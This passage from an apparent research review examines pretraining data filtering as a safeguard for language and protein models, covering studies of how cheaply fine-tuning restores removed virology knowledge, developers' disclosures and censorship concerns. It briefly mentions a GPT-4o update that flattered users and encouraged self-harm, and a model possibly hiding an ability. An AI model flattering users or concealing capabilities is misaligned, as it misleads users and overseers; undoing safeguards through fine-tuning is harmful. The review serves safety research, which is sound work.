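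The cost of computation is not much of an obstacle to fine-tuning. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs would cost about $50. They assume the reported 17 hours on two processors covered all four runs, so a single run that adjusts all the parameters would take close to ten processor-hours, at $5 each. If one run took the full 17 hours, it would cost about $170, which almost anyone could still afford.

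Restoring the knowledge in Glarou and Jaggi's models would cost far less. Fine-tuning compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so if we scale down from $50, the 2.09 million tokens that their most resistant model needed would cost about five cents. Even a cost twenty or a thousand times higher would not deter anyone.

Discussing their own results, O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning already has the hardware, software and skill to run thousands. They argue that the real obstacle is getting suitable text, and note that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

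That figure probably overstates what an attacker would have to spend. It covers three subjects, and much of the work went into writing and checking exam questions, which an attacker would not need for training. Scientific papers are cheaper to gather. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a good fine-tuning set would take potentially tens of thousands of dollars and considerable help from experts. They add that truly hazardous text could be much harder to collect than proxy material. They also chose not to release the documents their filter removed.

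The difficulty of collecting suitable fine-tuning data protects a model against some people more than others. Someone who knows which papers matter and can judge their quality already has much of the expertise that was meant to be kept out of the model, and so gains less from restoring it there. But collecting papers on a subject takes less skill than understanding them, and a restored model might help someone understand them. Also, once one group has restored an open-weight model, it can publish the result for others to use without collecting any data.

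The experiments provide little evidence about how strong the bottleneck is, because in all of them the researchers fine-tuned on plentiful text that closely matched the test. O'Brien and colleagues say that the relationship between the effort spent on a dataset and the effect of fine-tuning on it is not well understood. Researchers could study it safely with proxy topics by asking people with different levels of training to assemble datasets on a fixed budget, then fine-tuning the same filtered model on each. If beginners' datasets worked nearly as well as experts', the main argument for filtering open-weight models would be much weaker.

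### Keeping knowledge in removable parameters

Filtering also takes the knowledge away from people with good reasons to use it. A developer who wants one version of a model for the public and another for biosecurity laboratories has to train two models. Gradient routing, which confines a subject to parameters that the developer can later delete, can produce both versions from a single training run.

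In their Wikipedia model, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads (the parts that combine information from different tokens) and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. After they deleted the reserved parameters, restoring the model's biology knowledge took 92 million tokens, the same as after the broader filter. Recovery may have been slow partly because the model was slightly weaker overall. When the researchers compared it with filtered models whose training was stopped at the same level of general ability, its recovery eventually matched that of the model with the narrower filter.

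Anthropic and AE Studio's method with four removable groups of neurons is called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Roland and colleagues, who describe it in detail, trained their main model, which had 800 million parameters, on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each subject. On virology text, training always updated the virology module but updated the shared parameters only about half the time. Even so, deleting the module worked about as well as filtering.

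The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 0.5 million tokens of a removed subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, but the fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about hazardous text.

GRAM worked better than filtering when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues measured a model's knowledge of a subject by how far through training an ordinary model reached the same level. With half of the training data unlabelled, filtered models had as much knowledge of the removed subjects as an ordinary model 85 per cent of the way through training, compared with 60 per cent for GRAM. This is probably because unlabelled text on a subject mainly changed the parameters already reserved for that subject, as Shilov and colleagues' unlabelled Spanish stories did.

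One GRAM model with four modules can be set up in 16 ways, one for each combination of subjects, while filtering would take 16 training runs to cover them all. A developer could keep a full version for trusted users and delete the modules before publishing the weights. They would then have to protect the full version from theft, unlike a developer who filters. Deleting modules also would not stop a model from using information in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their own method to share this weakness with filtering.

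Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. The researchers don't yet know how the method interacts with the later stages of training that turn a language model into an assistant. Those stages could strengthen or weaken the separation between modules.

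## Protein and genome models filtered by sequence similarity

When a model trained on filtered text still answers questions about the removed subject, it is hard to tell whether the filter missed documents or the model inferred the answers from harmless ones. These explanations are easier to separate in models trained on biological sequences. Public databases record which organism each sequence comes from, so a developer can remove a whole category with few misses, and biologists have a standard way to measure how similar two sequences are.

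A protein is a chain of amino acids, nearly always of 20 kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. They write a genome as a much longer string, using only four different letters. A protein or genome language model learns to predict letters in these strings, as an ordinary language model learns to predict words. Researchers use such models to estimate what a mutation will do, predict a protein's shape and design new proteins. The same abilities might help someone make a virus more dangerous, and developers usually publish the models' weights.

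### Similarity by alignment

To compare two sequences, a program lines them up, allowing for gaps, and counts the positions where the letters match. If a copy differs from the original at every fifth letter, the two are still 80 per cent identical by this measure, although they share no five-letter shingle.

Biologists infer that two sequences are homologous, meaning they descend from a common ancestor, if they are similar enough over most of their length. Two long proteins that match at 30 per cent of their positions are usually related, so a low similarity threshold is more useful for proteins than for text, where even unrelated recipes share many stock phrases.

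Proteins with quite different sequences can also do the same job, which is the nearest biological equivalent of a paraphrase. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2025) used their model ESM3 to design a new fluorescent protein, described in the supplement to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*. It glows like natural fluorescent proteins, but its sequence is on average only 51 per cent identical to those of the proteins from corals and their relatives, and 33 per cent identical to those of the group that includes the best-known jellyfish protein. A filter that searched for close matches to the jellyfish proteins would probably miss it. *From prompts to genomes* points out that similarity becomes weaker evidence as designed sequences differ more from natural ones.

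### The exclusions for Evo 2 and ESM3-open

Evo 2 is a genome model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe its training set of more than 8.8 trillion letters of DNA in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as people, animals and plants) but kept bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. They said they wanted to avoid spreading the ability to manipulate and design viruses that cause human disease, since anyone can download the model.

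Brixi and colleagues found that the model predicted the excluded viral genomes poorly, and that its estimates of how mutations would affect proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. When they tried to make it produce such proteins, the output was effectively random. They warned that further training might get around the exclusion.

These checks show what Evo 2 cannot do, but not how much of that is due to the filter, because viral proteins are difficult for many models. Measuring the filter's effect would require comparing Evo 2 with an otherwise identical model trained on the viruses as well.

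The developer of ESM3-open, EvolutionaryScale, did make that comparison. ESM3-open is a protein model with 1.4 billion parameters, and Hayes and colleagues filtered its training data in three steps:

1. They listed about four million sequences that a public database labels as viral and that resemble almost nothing except other viral sequences.
2. They made a second list of sequences from organisms on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. This added 147,000 non-viral sequences and 40,000 viral ones.
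3. They removed every training sequence that aligned closely enough with anything on either list.

The researchers added fuzzy matching as the third step because earlier work had found that a protein model's performance on a sequence depends closely on how many similar sequences it trained on. Removing only the listed sequences would have left similar ones in the training data. In total, the filter removed 10.6 million sequences. EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* lists 2.78 billion natural proteins in the remaining set, so the loss was only about 0.4 per cent.

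Hayes and colleagues also removed 9,462 of the 68,103 keywords that a user can use to describe the protein they want. They kept keywords that also apply to harmless proteins, unless the keywords contained a term on their list of virus and toxin names.

One test compared the filtered model with an unfiltered one trained with the same amount of computation. It measured how well each model's predictions of the effects of mutations matched laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Filtering lowered the score from 0.28 to 0.17 on viral proteins, but only from 0.46 to 0.45 on other proteins. On the viral proteins, the filtered model does about as well as a fixed table of how readily amino acids replace one another, which contains no information about any particular protein.

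Hayes and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that ESM3-open has essentially no information about how the tested viral families evolved. Two methods can get the same score for different reasons, and the filtered model did nearly as well as the unfiltered one at predicting the shapes of viral proteins (0.56 compared with 0.60).

### Twenty-three models and four filters

The most informative study is the one by Maiwald and colleagues, which the UK AI Security Institute published in October 2026. They trained models from scratch with the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The unfiltered corpus had 49.5 million sequences, each representing a cluster of similar ones, and the researchers made four filtered versions of it:

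| What the filter removes | Sequences removed | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses, and non-viral sequences similar to them | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The first three filters use only labels. The widest filter also removes any sequence that is at least 30 per cent identical to a viral one over at least 80 per cent of its length. Viruses and their hosts exchange genes, so many sequences that are not labelled as viral meet this threshold, and they make up more than four fifths of what the filter removes.

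Maiwald and colleagues trained a model of every size on every corpus, except at the largest size, where they used only the unfiltered corpus and the corpora from the two widest filters. The 23 models were trained to predict hidden amino acids in each sequence, each using about 315 billion tokens, where a token is one amino acid.

The main test was the same task on sequences kept out of training. The next table gives the increase in loss on viral proteins, measured in nats, a logarithmic unit. The last column converts the combined increase into the drop in the probability that the model typically assigns to the correct amino acid.

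| Parameters | Viruses removed by label | Added by also removing similar sequences | Combined fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 | 0.6% |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 | 2% |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 | 8% |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 | 15% |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 | 23% |

On non-viral proteins, filtering changed the loss by at most 0.008 nats at any size, which is less than 1 per cent in probability.

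### What the similarity match added

Removing the similar sequences had no detectable effect in the two smallest models but increased the damage by half in the largest. Small models probably cannot learn much from a virus's distant relatives, while larger ones can. A developer who tested the filter on a small model would therefore have concluded that fuzzy matching discarded data for no benefit.

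Filtering by similarity was much less efficient per sequence than filtering by label. At three billion parameters, removing a similar sequence raised the loss about a ninth as much as removing one labelled as viral. But the extra removals hardly changed the models' performance on other proteins. Some of the matched sequences may also be viral genes that the database lists under the host's name, in which case the similarity filter was partly correcting the labels.

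Filtering by sequence similarity made a bigger difference on a second test, which measured how well a model's internal representations predict which parts of a protein, far apart in its sequence, touch when it folds. At 650 million parameters, removing viruses by label lowered precision on viral proteins by 1.7 percentage points. Removing similar sequences as well increased the drop to 3.6 points. Related proteins often keep the same shape long after their sequences have diverged, so distant relatives may be especially useful for learning shapes.

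Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of model size and corpus, so the exact magnitude of any single difference is uncertain. The steady increase from one model size to the next is harder to attribute to chance.

### Why the effect grew with size

The gap widened because the unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins as model size increased. On a third test, predicting the effects of mutations, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 between the smallest and largest sizes. With all labelled viruses removed from the training data, it rose by 0.071, or 36 per cent as much (margin of error 13 to 60 per cent). On non-viral proteins, the two models improved by almost exactly the same amount.

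That remaining 36 per cent is relevant to text filtering too. The label-based filter left few viruses behind, so missed viruses probably don't explain most of the improvement. The larger models probably applied what they had learned from other proteins. Even a text classifier that catches nearly all hazardous documents might leave a similar remainder.

Longer training also widened the gap. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.058 nats after a sixth of the training and by 0.147 at the end. Training stopped at 150,000 steps, against 500,000 for the original ESM-2, so a fully trained model would probably show a larger effect. At least for this kind of data, this is evidence against the worry that a filtered model will catch up with enough training by learning from the remaining data.

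### Uneven effects

Filtering out all sequences labelled as viral raised the loss on viral proteins at every model size. It clearly lowered precision on the contact test only in models with at least 150 million parameters, and scores for mutation effects only in models with at least 650 million. A developer who relied on one test could have concluded that the filter worked or that it failed, depending on the test.

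In the mutation tests on the two largest models, filtering harmed predictions of a viral protein's fitness (how well it does its job) more than predictions of its stability (how well it holds its shape). Stability depends on physical rules that apply to all proteins, so a model can learn much about it from non-viral ones, while fitness depends more on the particular protein's function.

The averages also hide large differences between viruses, so a moderate average loss is a poor guide to the effect on any particular virus. In the largest model, the family that the unfiltered model predicted best accounted for about 78 per cent of the total increase in loss among the families with enough test sequences. Filtering generally reduced performance most on the families that the unfiltered model predicted well, and for some families it made almost no difference to the mutation scores.

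The narrower filters gave a more encouraging result. In models with 650 million parameters, removing some virus families reduced performance mainly on those families and had little effect on the others. The models therefore did not easily make up for the missing data with data from other families. Maiwald and colleagues take this as support for restricting access to the most sensitive sequence data.

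### The cost of recovery

Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored average performance at every model size. For the largest model, the slowest task to recover took 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end processor, which Maiwald and colleagues price at $47 to $79. The range is wide because they tested that model at only four points during fine-tuning. At the same prices, training the model from scratch would have cost roughly $20,000, so undoing the filter cost at most 0.4 per cent as much.

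This recovery seems genuine, whereas Glarou and Jaggi's models may mostly have learned the style of medical papers. The protein models also recovered on mutation tests, which compare their predictions with laboratory results. When the researchers gave the recovered model and the unfiltered one the same further training, the two finished within 0.001 of each other on viral proteins the training had not covered. Recovery was less complete on individual tests, and on a few the recovered model remained clearly below the unfiltered one.

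Larger models cost more to restore. They learned faster from each step of fine-tuning but had further to catch up. The researchers suggest that cost could become an obstacle for much larger models, though even a hundredfold increase would leave it below $8,000.

Training on harmless data also reduced the filter's effect. When the researchers trained the largest filtered model on mutation measurements from non-viral proteins only, its average score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 per cent of the gap to the original unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between the two narrowed only from 0.116 to 0.091. Most of the filtered model's gain was therefore a general improvement at the task, though someone who wants to use the model may not care much where the gain came from.

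### Fine-tuning Evo 2 without a baseline

A year earlier, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned one copy of the seven-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on genomes of viruses that infect humans and, as a control, another on bacteriophage genomes. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of letters that remain plausible at each position under the model's predictions. DNA has four letters, so random predictions give a perplexity of 4.

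On 12 viral genomes that none of the versions had trained on, the median perplexity was 3.83 for the original model, 3.73 for the control and 3.55 for the version fine-tuned on human viruses. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. On the genomes used for fine-tuning, perplexity fell to 2.16, but memorisation may explain some of the drop.

The researchers also tested whether the models could pick out mutations with a particular effect in a virus that was new to all of them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the original model and the control did no better than guessing. The model trained on human viruses scored 0.59, and an existing tool built for the task scored 0.8.

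Black and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can get around data exclusion to some degree. Their results support a modest version of that claim, since the model improved but remained much less useful than an existing tool. The results may understate what fine-tuning can do, because limited computing power forced the researchers to cut the model's input from a million letters to 4,096, which may have damaged the model.

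The experiment could not show what fraction of the lost ability fine-tuning restored, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with. Training one would have meant repeating a run of 2.4 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning restored everything if an unfiltered model would also have scored about 0.6, but most of the loss remained if it would have scored 0.8. Maiwald and colleagues trained their own models largely to make this comparison possible.

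*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025), a second study of open biological models, similarly reports that fine-tuning rapidly restored excluded knowledge in some cases. It also reports that a filtered model may already contain some relevant information before any fine-tuning.

### Lessons for text

The filtering effect grows with model size, as Rathi and Radford also found for medical text, which makes it less likely that their result was specific to medicine or to their models. The warning about small trial runs should also apply to text filters. If removing related material shows a benefit only in larger models, developers who test filters on small models may choose one that is too narrow.

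The low cost of recovery applies less well to language models. In biology, the labels that make filtering easy also make it easy to find the removed data, most of which is in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues therefore left the cost of collecting data out of their estimate, but they caution that this omission may not be reasonable for other kinds of data. They note that someone who wants to fine-tune a filtered language model may not have a suitable dataset.

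Fuzzy matching for text also can't rely on common ancestry. Related proteins still match at many positions because they inherited them from the same ancestor, whereas two people who independently describe the same technique may share hardly any wording. The 30 per cent match is closer in effect to Shilov and colleagues' broader Wikipedia filter, which also reduced the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. But removing nearly two million non-viral sequences did almost no harm to the protein models, perhaps because tens of millions of others with the same general patterns remained in the corpus.

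## What AI developers report about their own filters

For ESM3-open, EvolutionaryScale published the number of protein sequences it had removed and a comparison with an unfiltered model. Developers of language models reveal much less. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues listed Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the companies that had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. They complained that none had given precise details of what it removed, how much, by what method, or how it judged the result.

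### Disclosures up to October 2025

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) looked at organisations that had released a large general model in 2025 and selected the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They then recorded how much information the documentation for each organisation's most downloaded model contained about selecting training data for safety.

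| Amount written | Models |
|---|---|
| A dedicated section | Granite 3.3 (IBM) |
| A paragraph | gpt-oss (OpenAI), Nemotron Nano (NVIDIA), Phi-4 (Microsoft) |
| One to three sentences | Qwen3 (Alibaba), Gemma 3 (Google) |
| Nothing | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek), GLM-4.5 (Z.ai), EXAONE Deep (LG), LLaDA (GSAI-ML) |

Even some of the longer passages describe safety training at a later stage rather than filtering of a pretraining corpus. The survey did not assess the quality of any filter, and a developer that wrote nothing about filtering may still have done it. Casper and O'Brien also led the study that made the original complaint, so the survey is not an independent check, although anyone can repeat the count.

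OpenAI disclosed more than most developers. In its model card for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from August 2025, it said it had filtered out harmful text, especially on biosecurity, by reusing filters from the earlier GPT-4o. It also published a separate paper on what gpt-oss could do after hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release, and they wrote that the OpenAI researchers found the filtering ineffective.

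That result is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the amount of text it removed. A weak result would count as evidence against filtering in general if the filter deleted 8 per cent of the corpus, as O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist did, but would be unsurprising if it deleted only a few thousand documents about weapons. Casper and colleagues similarly note that model cards often omit both the amount of data filtered and the computation used to filter it.

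Google has disclosed less about Gemma, its family of open-weight models. For Gemma 3, it filtered text to reduce unsafe output and to remove some personal and other sensitive information. Google released Gemma 4 in the European Union in April 2026 with a public summary of its training data, last updated on 31 July (Google, 2026). The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin gave the summary a C in its assessment, *Gemma 4*. The grade also covers where the data came from, so it is only weak evidence of how well Google disclosed its filtering.

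Meta's published practice is closer to ordinary data cleaning than to a filter for dangerous science. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, cite Meta's Llama 3 paper, which describes removing duplicates, personal information, and websites with unsafe, adult or low-quality content.

Among the Chinese developers, Alibaba wrote a few sentences about filtering, and DeepSeek and Z.ai wrote nothing about it. The companies' documents describe models from 2025, and all three have since released newer models.

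### The Beam report

A more recent example is Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection is an American company, and Beam is its first open-weight model, with 501 billion parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text. The report has a section on filtering the pretraining data for safety, in which the company describes three measures:

- It removed duplicate and near-duplicate text, so that the model would memorise less.
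- It used automated filters to remove or redact personal information.
- It filtered out sexual and other content that is "not safe for work".

None of these measures targets knowledge of weapons. Reflection says its future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms, which implies that Beam's did not. The section gives no amounts, error rates or measure of the filtering's effect on the model.

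The company gives much more detail about the safety training that followed. It reports that safety examples made up 1.6 per cent of one fine-tuning set, that a later stage used one harmless request for every five harmful ones, and how much each stage changed the refusal rate. In its tests, the finished model refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and answered 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. But Beam's weights are public, so people can remove these refusals with further training.

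Reflection also tested Beam on biology. The model scored 48.5 per cent on a molecular biology test, where a score of 33 per cent is better than the median expert, and 37.9 per cent on a harder test, where 14 per cent is better than the average biologist with a doctorate. These scores don't show what effect the filter had, because Reflection compared Beam with 12 other open models and not with an unfiltered version of Beam.

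Beam came eighth of the 13 models on both tests. Such comparisons matter to Reflection's safety argument because the company asks whether a release adds risk beyond what comparable open models already pose. It rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", its rating for a model that does not materially add to that existing risk. A developer that uses this standard has little reason to filter biology out of its training data as long as its rivals' models contain as much biological knowledge.

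Measuring a filter's effect properly at this scale would take a lot of computing. Beam's pretraining took about three weeks on 6,144 processors, and training an unfiltered version for comparison would have required the same again. A developer could compare a pair of small models instead, but Maiwald and colleagues found with protein models that such tests can underestimate a filter's effect on a large model.

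The 2025 complaint therefore still applies to Beam, most clearly on how much was removed and what effect that had. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss and Anthropic's 2025 filtering experiment are partial exceptions. Anthropic's experiment measured an effect, but in a research model rather than a version of Claude.

Even with fuller disclosure, outsiders would still have to trust the developer. Casper and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that could show, without revealing the rest of the training data, that a developer had excluded certain data. Producing such a proof currently takes far too much computation for models with billions of parameters and trillions of training tokens.

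### Known and unknown images in LAION-5B

Outsiders can check a filter when the dataset is public. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that common training datasets have contained illegal material. It cites a 2023 audit by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory. Thiel examined LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned images, which developers had used to train image generators.

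Child-protection organisations keep fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images. Some of these fingerprints still match after someone resizes or compresses an image. Thiel used them to find hundreds of known images in the dataset. To find uncatalogued images, he needed other methods, including classifiers and a search for images with embeddings close to those of the known ones. Outside specialists then confirmed many of these new candidates.

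LAION, which created the dataset, took it offline. In 2024 it released a cleaned version after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection groups and other partners. The cleaned version could still link to illegal images that were on none of those lists.

Conditions for fingerprinting were unusually good here because specialist organisations had spent years building the catalogue and had legal authority to hold it, and because a copied image usually remains recognisable. Hazardous technical text has no comparable public catalogue, and people can reword it.

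### Anthropic's case against filtering more

In 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on social media why the company had looked into filtering training data for chemical and biological weapons content but decided not to rely on it.

Wei accepted that a model without dangerous knowledge would be safer even if someone jailbroke it or stole its weights. But when Anthropic removed only text directly related to chemical and biological weapons, it had a relatively small effect on the model's abilities in those subjects. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research might have improved the results, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists.

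His other objection was that models increasingly look things up for themselves. Anthropic had also tried filtering what models find this way, but this did not give it enough assurance. The company prefers classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers, because it can update them whenever someone finds a new way past them.

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt shared this statement on an online forum, where people who had worked on filtering challenged it. One of them, who had helped write O'Brien and colleagues' paper, welcomed the information but wanted much more detail before drawing conclusions. He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or a multi-stage filter, whether its tests resembled textbook questions or practical tasks, and whether it had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. He also asked whether the company had replaced the deleted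 text with harmless text on related subjects. In his team's work, replacing the flagged documents with general biology text had prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge.

Another participant asked why Anthropic had become more pessimistic since its 2025 experiment, which had seemed encouraging. The pessimism may not conflict with the experiment's result. Filtering removed a third of the model's lead over random guessing, but that lead was less than nine percentage points, so people could describe the result as either a large reduction or a small effect.

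A third comment in the discussion suggested that the difference came from the standard Anthropic was applying. According to this comment, the company had filtered some weapons-related text for Claude Opus 4, hoping to keep the model below the ability level at which its rules require stronger protections. Anthropic could not show that the model was below that level, so it activated the protections as a precaution. A filter that removes half of the relevant ability fails if the aim is to rule out serious help to an attacker, but a developer with no other durable safeguard may still find that reduction worth having.

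### Broad subjects and narrow behaviours

Bengio and colleagues reach a moderately favourable judgement in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They call filtering an effective way to limit some unwanted capabilities and think it shows promise for making open-weight models resist harmful fine-tuning. They also list reasons why it is difficult:

- Filtering a large dataset is expensive, introduces errors and can lower the quality of what remains.
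- Text on the internet is in many languages, and moderation carries cultural biases.
- Whether a passage is harmful often depends on the context.

In their view, filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Their main example of success with a broad domain is *Deep Ignorance*. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), another review, similarly distinguishes complex fields such as science and engineering, of which a model may be made robustly ignorant, from simpler tendencies such as toxicity. According to the review, this difference makes it harder for a developer to choose safeguards in advance by their expected effectiveness.

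The agreement between these reviews is weaker evidence than it looks because both rely on the same few experiments, especially O'Brien and colleagues'. Casper, who co-led that study, was also in the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering whole scientific or engineering domains builds more durable safeguards than filtering niche topics. Wei's account fits this, since Anthropic's narrow filter had little effect and he expected an effective one would have to be very broad. The two sides largely agree that a filter must be broad to work, but they disagree about how much useful science a developer would have to give up.

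The public evidence on that loss comes mostly from small models and general exams. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist lowered the MMLU score by less than two percentage points, but MMLU does not test whether a model can help a virologist with current research, the kind of use Wei wanted to protect. Wei gave no figures for the loss he expected. Anthropic could do much to resolve the argument by publishing how much research-level biology and how much dangerous ability its broader filters removed.

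### Open models, closed models and search tools

The case for filtering training data is strongest for open-weight models, because other safeguards work least well on them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own computers, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss, because users can keep their own copies, and people were downloading the larger version more than three million times a month. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. The classifiers that Anthropic prefers offer no protection for open-weight models.

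Companies that release open-weight models have limited reasons to pay for filtering. Casper and colleagues observe that any technical safeguard for such models will resist only a certain amount of tampering, so a developer would bear the whole cost for a partial benefit that goes mostly to the public.

One participant in the forum discussion objected to filtering the training data of closed models. The participant argued that even a model with a perfect filter could find dangerous information with a search tool, so the company would still have to monitor the model's use or train it not to help. If those methods worked, according to the participant, the company would not need the filter.

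O'Brien and colleagues expect some attacks to get past monitoring classifiers, and a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge would limit the damage. They also think filtering could support safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. If a model still cannot do something dangerous after determined attempts to fine-tune it, the company has strong evidence that the model lacks the ability rather than hiding it.

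The dilemma also depends on the assumption that a search tool makes up for missing knowledge. Casper and colleagues doubt this, because human experts find answers in their own field more easily than beginners do. A filtered model might similarly choose poor search terms or fail to recognise the important paper. They know of no direct test of this in large models. Researchers could run one safely by giving filtered and unfiltered models the same search tool and a long task in a harmless subject.

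The researcher who had worked with O'Brien and colleagues also proposed a way to reduce the harm to science. A company would pretrain one model on filtered data and then make two versions of it. More than 99 per cent of users would get a general version, which might be useful up to roughly the first year of a doctorate. The company would train the other version further on the removed text and offer it only to registered users such as biologists.

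This would take far less computation than two complete training runs. But it relies on further training being able to restore the removed knowledge, which makes filtering less effective elsewhere. The company would also have to decide who qualifies, and students or researchers without a well-known institution behind them might struggle to register.

### The censorship objection

A filter that can remove virology from a corpus can also remove text about a massacre or an opposition party. Ball and Hackemann argue that the methods developers use to make models safe are dual-use, and that governments and companies already use them for censorship and manipulation. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it benefits a few powerful actors and disadvantages users who cannot see or challenge the decision.

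They consider pretraining filters the hardest of these methods to misuse, because a censor would need enormous computing resources and control over the whole training process. But these filters also have the deepest effect. A user may get around a model's refusal, but cannot get it to describe an event that was absent from its training data. Simple word lists can remove particular facts or events, while classifiers can remove more abstract ideas and viewpoints. Better language models are making such classifiers easier to build.

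Ball and Hackemann's main evidence comes from China. They cite a 2024 *Financial Times* article reporting that Chinese AI companies begin by filtering out "problematic" information and building lists of forbidden keywords. The Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, has also been developing a "mainstream values corpus" of approved text for training models. Censorship can also spread without a developer choosing it. Western models have given censored answers to questions in simplified Chinese because the Chinese government heavily influences the text available in that language.

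These examples show that the danger is real, but not that research on hazard filters has added much to it. Governments used keyword lists to control the internet long before anyone filtered a corpus for biology. Censors also have easier methods. According to Ball and Hackemann, China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to test their models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party.

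A well-known political event is also hard to filter out. The details of a laboratory method may appear in a few specialised papers, but people mention a famous protest in memoirs, news reports and song lyrics, often without naming it. A censor would have to delete much other text to remove it, unless the state had already cleared most mentions from the web. Research that helps classifiers recognise indirect references would make such events easier to remove, so the objection about censorship is likely to become stronger as filters improve.

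Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue. They call for competition between many models, better audits and public education, and they want researchers to think more about how others might use their work. Audits would require information that most developers' reports omit, including the categories of text removed and the amount in each. Developers can publish this information without spreading dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code and models but withheld the documents that the filter had removed. A company that filtered only hazardous science could do the same, and an outside auditor could then run the code on ordinary political and historical text to see what it deletes.
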